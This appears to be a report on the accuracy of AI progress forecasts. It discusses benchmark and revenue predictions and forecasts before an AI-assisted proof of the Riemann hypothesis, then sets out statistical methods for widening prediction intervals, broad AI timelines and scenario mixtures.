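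The forecasts that were too high were also too narrow. Outcomes below the median fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, those outcomes would have fallen below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and the 50th. The questions were somewhat imperfect measures of AI progress. Those on computing included supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and most of the questions closed before, or soon after, the release of ChatGPT.

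AI researchers have sometimes given wide enough ranges in their forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 of them on when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers about six years later and judged the predicted overall pace to be about right. Nearly all the results fell within the researchers' 90% intervals. The one exception was the video game Angry Birds, which took AI longer than they expected.

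Todd's record shows how hard it is to judge from a few forecasts whether someone's ranges are too narrow or too wide. Three of his five outcomes were inside his ranges or on course to be. If those ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's questions usually do, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of five outcomes to fall inside them, so his ranges may have been reasonable. However, both misses were large and on the slow side, which is evidence against his forecasts.

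A forecaster who expects fast progress can also be fairly well calibrated. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance. An August review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), found that AI had probably managed three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. AI had arguably managed one of the harder tasks by producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, though it may not have written the paper.

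If Cotra's probabilities were right, she should expect AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities still looked reasonable because they had allowed for progress faster than her central expectation. Ten forecasts are too few to show whether the probabilities were right, and AI was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks.

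### Capability and deployment

The failed forecasts about radiologists and taxis suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how quickly it will change the world. Open Philanthropy's results fit this pattern fairly well, and so does the overestimate of public concern by respondents to the AI Digest survey. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

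Revenue is the main exception. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most panellists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. People can pay for a coding assistant as soon as it saves them time, even if they have to correct its mistakes, whereas a hospital or a taxi company can replace a worker only if the system is very reliable and regulators permit it. Forecasts of deployment may need different corrections depending on how much human supervision remains.

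Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark can mislead people about AI's usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's time horizons with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation puts the best AI's 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

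Naam's comparison is a problem for anyone who uses METR's benchmark to predict when AI will automate research. The AI Futures Project did this in its original model, but now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The comparison doesn't show that forecasts of progress on the benchmark itself were too fast, because real work is messier and includes tasks that no one has confirmed can be done. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, an AI system has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach an 80% success threshold, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can never reach it.

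## Why did almost no one expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026?

Most forecasters thought AI was unlikely to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2026, but few ruled it out. Where we can estimate the probability they gave to what happened, it is usually between 3% and 10%. Many relied on how slowly human mathematicians had solved such problems, and some didn't update old estimates as AI improved. People outside the AI companies also didn't know what those companies were working on. Some forecasts were less wrong than they look, because they were about when a mathematics institute would recognise a solution.

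### Six months in 2026

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians use those points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for solving each one since 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

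There were several warnings. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By July, Roytburg (2026) was reporting in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that AI had cracked "yet another century-old problem". In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

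On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 results at once. Williams counts 706, while Häggström (*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed it was valid.

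### The probability of the actual date

According to Todd, a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, but the median doesn't show how likely they thought it was in 2026.

In July 2025, the Metaculus page *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) also listed the site's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis. The 65 forecasters had a median of April 2044 and gave a 25% chance to a date before 19 June 2030, which was about 59 months away. The proof came about 16 months later, in November 2026. If the forecasters thought each of those 59 months equally likely, they gave a proof by then about a 7% chance.

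The same method works for forecasts about any Millennium problem, which can be checked against OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. The table includes figures from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from Todd, from the Metaculus page *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), and from *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a play-money market on Manifold. The table assumes Todd made his forecast at about the same time as the LEAP experts. The last row comes from a later LEAP survey that Williams cites.

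| Forecasters | When | Event | Stated probability | Share for the actual date or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Someone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | 25% by June 2030 | 7% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 31% by the end of 2029 | 8% |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by the end of 2027 | 4% |
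| Todd | Probably 2025 | The same | 7% by the end of 2027 | 3% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Someone solves the next Millennium problem | 25% by October 2028 | 7% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Someone solves another Millennium problem | 10% by the end of 2026 | 10% |

These estimates are rough and probably a little high, because most forecasters would have expected AI to improve and so given later months higher probabilities. Even so, events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. All six forecasts erred in the same direction, but the errors share a cause, so they count as only one surprise.

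The Metaculus forecasters erred on the Riemann hypothesis mainly by centring their distribution on too late a date. The distribution was already very wide, with its middle half running from 2030 to 2075.

Forecasts from the last few weeks before the proof look worse, but anyone who spreads a forecast over many years has to give any particular week a very small probability. Häggström notes that the median forecast on Metaculus was still 2035 only days before the proof, and that a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. If the chance of a proof were the same each month, a median of 2035 would imply a chance of a little under 1% for the next 40 days.

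The AI model Claude gave a much lower figure. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At that rate, the hypothesis would have had an even chance of remaining unproved for another 150 years.

A low probability for a short period can be right. In January 2025, the 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, and it didn't. But their forecast works out to a yearly rate more than three times as high as Claude's, although theirs covered all six open problems. They also made it before AI had solved any famous problem.

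### How one superforecaster reasoned

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* how he estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem. He gave it 2% by the end of 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave about 20% by 2030.

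Mayland counted AI's help as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI, though he allowed for some disagreement about that. He took "solved" to mean accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would therefore have to appear by the end of 2025. He thought the chance of that was negligible, so he gave only 2%.

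Next he looked for a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes, but Mayland thought this overstated the pace of progress because the problems are much older than the prizes. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and mathematicians had precisely stated P versus NP, a problem about the limits of computers, by 1971. He estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average.

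The choice of base rate makes a large difference. One solution every 25 years implies about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030. One solution in 700 years of combined effort (seven problems for a century each) implies about a 4% chance that any of the remaining six will be solved by then.

But the problems' history before 2000 is a biased guide, because the institute chose only problems that were still unsolved. Fermat's Last Theorem, which was older than any of them, could not be on the list because Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s. Both base rates also come from people working without capable AI.

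Mayland did not let the base rate determine his forecast. He considered AI's scores on mathematical tests but was unsure how relevant they were, because a Millennium problem requires deep thought over a very long time. He also kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. A problem that people had failed to solve for a century might not be as hard for a machine.

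A remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. In January 2025 Hassabis said the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis, who had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, was exaggerating. But Hassabis also knew about work that outsiders couldn't see. Murphy and colleagues quote a LEAP panellist who cited a report that 20 people had been working on the problem in secret for three years.

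Hassabis's remark was a better guide than the base rate. AI solved Navier–Stokes about two months after the period Hassabis had given ended, although the solution came from OpenAI rather than DeepMind. According to LEAP, panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored his remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced its solution, that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems.

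Finally, Mayland imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He could have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for AI. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress, which was a reason to raise his forecast.

### Right about the rules, wrong about the world

Mayland's 2% will almost certainly look accurate when the deadline arrives at the end of 2027. AI solved two Millennium problems in 2026, but the two-year wait after publication can't end by then. Anyone who read his 2% as the chance that AI would solve a problem by the deadline would have been badly misled.

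We can partly correct for the rule by moving Mayland's dates back two years. The institute could accept a solution by the end of 2030 only if it appeared by the end of 2028. If he applied the rule consistently, he gave at least a 40% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028, and 2% by the end of 2025. Spreading the difference evenly over those three years gives about 11% by September 2026. On this reading, his forecast was better than any in the table.

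The experts' median forecast of 10% for the end of 2027 is harder to interpret because it seems to combine answers to two different questions. Murphy and colleagues found that many panellists with low forecasts had noticed the two-year rule and thought it made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. If everyone had applied the rule, the median for 2027 should have been near zero, so many of the others were presumably forecasting when AI would find a solution.

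The rule leaves some room for argument. LEAP's question requires a credible report from the institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution, but it does not require the institute to award the prize. The institute could therefore settle the question early by announcing that it accepts a proof. If it says nothing, the answer is "No".

Prediction markets have the same problem. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed traders giving an official award a 3% chance before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 38% before 2030. Neither publication in a journal nor a proof that one of the conjectures was false would count as an award. The 3% was reasonable, even though AI solved the first of two problems only three months later. The 13% was probably too high, because the prize requires a two-year wait after publication and no one had published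 a solution by the end of 2025. Traders who had underestimated AI may also have overestimated how fast the Clay Mathematics Institute would act.

The answers to other forecasting questions depend on who did the work. In February 2026, 16 traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave about a 25% chance to a proof in a prestigious journal. They attributed 20 percentage points of that to people and AI working together, 3 to AI alone and 1.7 to people alone. They were right that collaboration was the most likely method. But a collaboration may not count for a Metaculus question that requires an AI system to work independently. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right approach before it "far outpaced" him.

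### Testing the explanations

Many LEAP panellists mentioned how slow human mathematicians had been, which explains some of the low forecasts. Todd instead expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need original ideas. A mathematician on the LEAP panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques but seemed unable to come up with original ideas, and several panellists thought that would require an entirely new AI design.

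Tao said in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He may have been right, since Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas, one of them new. The mistake was to think that AI would take decades to help find such a connection.

Outdated predictions also made community forecasts look later than people's current views. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update their predictions, so he assumes their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Community forecasts are also less reliable when few people contribute. In July 2025, one Metaculus question had a median of 2044 for the Riemann hypothesis. Four months later, another question with only 21 forecasters had a median of December 2059.

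Forecasts of an independent AI solution on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) show how little some of these groups responded to events. In January 2025, 14 forecasters put the chance of a solution before 2030 at 39.3%. By June 2026, the figure had fallen to 26.5%. With a constant monthly chance and no news, it should have fallen to about 30% because less time remained. But there had been a lot of news, including AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad and its solution of the unit distance problem, and almost all of it should have raised the figure.

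Private information explains more of the new forecasts, such as Tao's, which neglect can't explain. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November, four days before he told the public. He was also using an unreleased Anthropic model. Prediction markets might not have revealed this information, because the rules that Solflare reproduces forbid anyone with important non-public information to trade.

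Outsiders could still have allowed for such secrets by assuming that AI companies had better models and results than they had announced. Much of the evidence was also public, since anyone who followed the October release knew that AI had solved hundreds of open problems and made progress on a weaker form of the hypothesis. Secrecy is therefore a much better explanation for why outsiders didn't expect a proof in November than for why they still expected to wait a decade or more.

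Claude also failed to treat the question itself as evidence. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless something has happened. If someone is 100 times as likely to ask this when a proof has just appeared or is about to, being asked would raise a probability of 0.05% to nearly 5%. Mowshowitz reports that when Claude looked back on its errors, it recognised this as the biggest.

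The mistake is notable because AI systems had become good forecasters. The day before the announcement, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as Claude were only about six months behind. He also warned that no one yet knew how well this success would carry over to other kinds of question. Human panellists could infer less from the question's wording, because LEAP's organisers might have asked about Millennium problems at any time.

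### Was the problem easier than people believed?

After the proof, some people suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had been easier than expected. Häggström thinks this is mostly a way to avoid concluding that AI has become very capable. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts that the problem may have been easier, but replies that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may then be easier than expected too.

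The hypothesis may have been within human reach. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has many problems. If his proof works, the traders who gave people alone a 1.7% chance will have underestimated human mathematicians too.

But AI solved hundreds of other problems in the same autumn, and mathematicians are unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that it was once reasonable to suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

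Soares's reply is most convincing for work that a computer can check, which includes many improvements to AI algorithms. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove theorems doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. If so, forecasters should expect more early surprises in those fields but shouldn't assume that AI will soon be equally good at tasks like planning a wedding.

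### The market on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that it would be solved in 2072. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* gave AI a 45% chance of settling it by 2050. Then, in about a week around the Riemann announcement, traders on the real-money market Kalshi raised their estimate of the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to above 50%.

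Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks the earlier 5% was too low and has no strong opinion on the new price for 2028. He objects more firmly to the 16% chance traders gave to a verified answer before 2027, then only 37 days away. He also thinks they put the chances of an answer by 2029, 2030 or 2035 too low.

The two prices are hard to reconcile. If the chance of an answer to P versus NP stayed at 16% every 37 days, the chance of having one by the start of 2028 would be about 85%, well above the market's figure. To believe both prices, a trader would have to think an answer was about three times as likely on any day in the next five weeks as on a day in 2027. That could make sense if an AI company already had an unpublished proof, and traders had just seen that such secrets were possible. But the Riemann proof was much stronger evidence of AI's general ability in mathematics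 than of anyone being within weeks of settling P versus NP.

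## How much wider should a forecast be?

The record of similar forecasts is the best guide to how wide a forecast should be. A 95% interval usually reaches about two stated standard deviations either side of the central estimate, but in some fields it should reach four, and in others eight. Forecasters with only a few years of data also need wide intervals. Their choice of scale for widening the forecast determines which outcomes gain the most probability. Wider forecasts are less informative, however, and widening is a poor way to correct a forecast centred in the wrong place.

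### Taking the spread from past errors

Some central banks already use past errors in this way. Since 2007, members of the committee that sets US interest rates have said whether they think the outlook is more or less uncertain than usual, using the average size of forecasters' errors over the past twenty years as the benchmark (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017, *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*).

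The main alternatives are to ask people for ranges or to simulate the economy with a model. People's ranges are usually too narrow, and Reifschneider and Tulip note that this is true of experts and even of people thoroughly warned about overconfidence. Simulations depend on the model being right, and they tend to understate uncertainty because economists design the model with hindsight. The Federal Reserve's simulated 70% intervals, though, were about as wide as those based on past errors.

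Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the use of past errors to forecast 18 quantities that the US government projects every year, such as oil prices and electricity sales. They measured the errors of projections up to 2002, used them to put a distribution around each later projection, and compared the results with what happened. The range between the government's high and low scenarios had contained only 14% of the outcomes. A normal distribution with the standard deviation of the past errors did better than the scenarios for almost all quantities. A distribution based on how much each quantity had fluctuated in the past did nearly as well, which is useful for forecasters who have no record of old forecasts.

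A forecaster who already states a standard deviation can use past errors to correct it. They can collect old forecasts of the same kind, calculate the normalised errors, and find the size that 95% of them stay below, ignoring their signs. If that size is 4, a 95% interval should extend four stated standard deviations either side of the central estimate. This method needs at least 19 past errors. The chance that the next error will be larger than all of the previous 19 is 1 in 20. With fewer past errors that chance is higher, so even the largest is too small to set a 95% interval.

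Shlyakhter gets round this by fitting a curve to all the errors. The curve depends on u, which measures how badly experts tend to understate their standard deviations. For errors of at least three stated standard deviations, and u of at least 1, the chance of an error larger than x is roughly

exp(−x/(0.7u + 0.6)).

For a 95% interval, this chance should be 5%, so x is 3.0 × (0.7u + 0.6), where 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20. The table shows how many stated standard deviations an interval needs on each side. Shlyakhter's fits gave a u of about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy projections.

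| Interval | Normal distribution | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.96 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 6.0 | 12.4 |

With u = 1, a 95% interval needs to be 2.0 times as wide as the normal one, and a 99% interval 2.3 times as wide. The two factors differ because the errors have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so multiplying every standard deviation by the same number would not be enough.

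Omar, who expected a benchmark score of 50 with a standard deviation of 5.5, gave a 0.1% probability to a score at least as high as the actual 67. With u = 1 he would have given it about 5%, and with u = 3 about 16%. But with u = 3 his 95% interval would run from about 5 to 95, which is almost uninformative for a test marked out of 100.

The same correction would be absurd for Ruth, whose standard deviation was already 20. Even with u = 1, her 95% interval would run from −28 to 128. Shlyakhter acknowledges that a default multiplier ignores the details of a particular forecast. He recommends applying it only after the usual calculation and stating it clearly so that readers can undo it, though he would prefer experts to include the correction in their own ranges.

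The multipliers also leave out the worst errors, which Shlyakhter's *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors* excluded as cases of using the wrong model. In the population data, even an interval of ten stated standard deviations on either side of the forecast would have contained the outcome for only 81% of the countries. When stated ranges are this unreliable, it makes more sense to discard them and start from the raw errors, as Kaack and colleagues did.

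### Allowing for short records

Suppose a quantity varies around a stable average, and a forecaster has five yearly readings with an average of 100 and a sample standard deviation of 4. The usual recipe gives a 95% interval of 100 ± 1.96 × 4, or 92 to 108. But five readings are too few to pin down either the average or the standard deviation. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, the correct interval is

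average ± 2.78 × √(1 + 1/5) × sample standard deviation.

The 2.78 comes from the Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The square root accounts for uncertainty in the average. Their product is 3.04, so the interval should run from 88 to 112.

A short record adds more uncertainty when the forecaster is extending a trend. The next table shows how far a 95% interval should reach on each side, in multiples of the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes. It uses the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's cost model, in which the yearly shocks are independent.

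| Yearly changes observed | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 6.2 |

Lafond and colleagues found that the logarithm of the price of solar modules fell by an average of 0.12 a year over 41 years, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Extending that trend for ten years gives a price of about 30% of today's, with a 95% interval from 10% to 89%. If the same two estimates came from only five yearly changes, the interval would run from 3% to 306%.

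Data from other technologies can partly make up for a short record. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. In their data, the standard deviation of the yearly changes is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in logarithms. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.4. If five years of data on such a technology suggest 0.1, those years were probably unusually steady.

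If the old forecasts behind a multiplier also relied on short records, their errors already include the effect of short records, so forecasters should not correct for it again.

### Choosing a scale

Suppose a forecaster's median for some AI milestone is 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 7 to 17 years. If the forecaster uses a normal distribution and doubles the interval's width in years, it runs from 2 to 22 years, and 6% of the probability falls on dates in the past. After the forecaster removes that part and rescales the rest, the milestone has a 7% chance of arriving within three years and a 1% chance of taking more than 30.

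Another forecaster has the same median but thinks in ratios, with an 80% interval from 8 to 18 years, a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. Doubling the width of this forecast on a logarithmic scale gives an interval from 5 to 27 years, with a 1% chance of arrival within three years and a 7% chance of a wait of more than 30. Compared with this forecaster, the first gained much more probability of an early arrival and much less probability of a late one.

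A logarithmic scale suits dates because the wait can't be negative and may be very long, but someone worried about early surprises should check the probability it implies for the next few years. If the milestone instead had the same chance of arriving each month, with the same median of 12 years, it would have a 16% chance of arriving within three years and an 18% chance of taking more than 30.

Prices also need a logarithmic scale. A forecast of twice the actual price is 100% too high, while a forecast of half the actual price is only 50% too low, even though both are off by a factor of two. Kaack and colleagues therefore used the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome.

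Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a suitable scale for widening their forecasts is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, which fits Todd's view that these steps are about equally large. Widening an interval on this scale moves the end with more room by more percentage points. For example, if a forecast score of 90% has an 80% interval from 83% to 94%, doubling the interval's log-odds width extends it to 73% to 96%.

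This scale would have kept impossible scores out of a widened forecast for the MATH benchmark in Steinhardt's 2021 contest. In percentage points, a 90% interval just wide enough to include the actual score of 50.3% would have started below zero. In log-odds, it would have run from 2% to 50%. But the scale would have corrected only part of the overconfidence, because a forecaster who had given a score above 20% only a 5% chance would still have had to multiply the standard deviation by 3.6 to get an interval that wide.

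### What extra width costs

The height of a forecast's probability curve at the outcome shows how much probability the forecaster placed near what happened. The table gives the geometric mean of this height over many forecasts, as a share of what a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same information would achieve. The geometric mean falls sharply if a forecaster sometimes gives the outcome almost no probability. The table assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution.

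| Forecast | Typical height at the outcome |
|---|---|
| Right centre, right standard deviation | 100% |
| Right centre, standard deviation three times too large | 52% |
| Right centre, standard deviation twice too large | 73% |
| Right centre, standard deviation half the correct size | 45% |
| Right centre, standard deviation a third of the correct size | 5% |
| Centre wrong by two standard deviations, right standard deviation | 14% |
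| The same wrong centre, widened by the best possible amount | 45% |

By this measure, a forecast that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow. A forecaster loses less by doubling a standard deviation unnecessarily than by leaving it at half the correct size.

Widening a biased forecast helps only up to a point. When the centre is wrong by two standard deviations, the best widening multiplies the stated standard deviation by 2.2, and the forecast then gives outcomes, on average, less than half the probability density that an ideal forecast would. Correcting the centre instead would make up the whole difference. To contain 95% of outcomes, the biased forecaster's intervals would have to be nearly twice as wide as an unbiased forecaster's, and almost every remaining miss would still be on the same side.

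Correcting the centre of a forecast is hard because past bias may not continue. Kaack and colleagues tried shifting each energy projection by the median of its past errors. This made most of the forecasts worse, and it worked well for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and home energy use. Judgment may not be reliable either. Reifschneider and Tulip cite a study that casts doubt on the Bank of England's past judgments about whether outcomes were more likely to be above or below its forecasts.

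A forecaster should check whether past forecasts were too high or too low before calculating how much to widen a new one. Widening is enough if the errors went both ways, but if nearly all went the same way, as with recent AI benchmarks, there is a case for moving the centre too. Moving it requires some reason to expect the bias to continue, such as a forecasting method that still assumes progress adds percentage points when it is multiplying.

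### The case for broad AI timelines

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have almost no past errors to learn from, because it hasn't happened yet. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that everyone should spread these forecasts over a wide range of dates. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave the same median and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

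Ord argues for a wide range mainly because well-informed people disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who states a narrow range must think that many equally capable people, some with evidence from other fields, are very unlikely to be right.

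He adds that many of the experts themselves have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives within about a year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

Ord describes his distribution as broader than Kokotajlo's. It is about four times as broad in years, but the two are similar when measured as ratios. The later end of Ord's interval is 33 times as far away as the earlier end, and for Kokotajlo's interval the ratio is at least 25. The forecasts differ mainly in their centres, although they are also for slightly different events.

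Disagreement among experts is an imperfect measure of how uncertain a forecaster should be. Experts who share a mistaken assumption will disagree too little, and the range of opinion may be too wide if some of them know much less than others. A wider forecast also gives little protection against a badly placed centre. Ord cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years away to about 5 years away within five years. A shift that large suggests that the earlier forecasts needed a different centre as well as more width.

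### When trends justify a narrower range

Farmer and Lafond make the best case for narrower forecasts, at least for technology costs. They accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that the breaks, which are included in their test errors, are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. They extended each technology's trend without knowing what caused its progress, and the errors were still close to the size their model predicted. Giving solar prices the same chance of rising as of falling would have meant ignoring good evidence.

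This argument works for quantities with a long record, such as some AI costs and, in time, maybe some benchmarks. It is less useful for AI timelines, because the date depends on how far away the goal is as well as how fast AI is improving. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong about the distance to the goal by a factor of 4 and about the rate of improvement by a factor of 2, and these errors are independent. The forecast waiting time will then typically be wrong by a factor of 4.7. If better trend data cut the error in the rate to a factor of 1.2, the error in the waiting time would fall only to a factor of 4.0. To narrow the forecast much further, the forecaster would need to learn what AI must be able to do before it transforms the world.

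Even a very broad forecast can help with a decision. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI roughly a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. *Enough about AI timelines*, a piece by campaigners, goes further and urges people to choose policies that would work on any timeline and to talk less about dates. One commenter agrees that planners rely too much on a median year, but argues that narrower ranges would still help them. This seems right when timing matters, as in choosing whether to start a ten-year research programme or spend the money this year.

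### When past errors stop being a guide

All of these methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Reifschneider and Tulip report that the predictability of the US economy has changed substantially over 30 years. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority of the interest-rate committee said growth and unemployment were harder to predict than the previous twenty years of errors implied. They relied on judgment because structural change is very difficult to measure while it is happening. Kaack and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future energy projections, because the government keeps revising its models and because technology, markets and regulations also change.

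The same difficulty is worse for AI forecasters. Ord points out that nine years earlier there were no large language models, so the errors of older forecasts come from a time when people were predicting very different systems. Progress also sped up in 2024, which makes errors from the slower period before it a doubtful guide. A forecaster can use only the recent errors, but a shorter record needs a wider forecast. In the simple case of a stable quantity, cutting the record from 20 observations to 5 raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.1 to 3.0.

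## How do mixtures of scenarios give a jump its probability?

When the pace of progress may have changed, past forecast errors may be a poor guide to future ones. A forecaster can instead describe several scenarios, give each a weight, and take the weighted average of their forecasts. An early surprise usually gets most of its probability from one unlikely scenario, so that scenario's weight matters more than the details of the most likely one. The hardest judgment is whether a surprise was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. AI forecasters had to make that judgment in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

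### Three scenarios

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI will reach some milestone within two years. Progress may continue at its present rate, accelerate or stall. The forecaster gives each scenario a weight, multiplies it by the estimated chance of reaching the milestone in that scenario, and adds up the results to get the forecast. Doing the same for every possible date would give a full mixture distribution.

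| Scenario | Weight | Chance of the milestone within two years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Acceleration | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Stall | 15% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.4% |

The acceleration scenario accounts for four fifths of the total, even though the forecaster thinks it unlikely. A forecast based only on the most likely scenario would have been 2%.

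Better data on the trend would barely change the total. If further work showed that the 2% should be 1% or 3%, the total would become 6.7% or 8.1%. But moving ten percentage points of weight from acceleration to the trend would lower the total to 3.6%, and moving ten points the other way would raise it to 11.2%. Forecasters tend to have much more data about the trend than about the chance of departing from it, so they can easily spend most of their effort on the part that affects the total least.

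Similarly, the stall scenario can supply most of the probability of very late dates. Suppose the chance of still waiting after 20 years is 60% in a stall, 5% if the trend continues and almost zero under acceleration. The total chance is then 12.5%, of which the stall contributes 9 percentage points.

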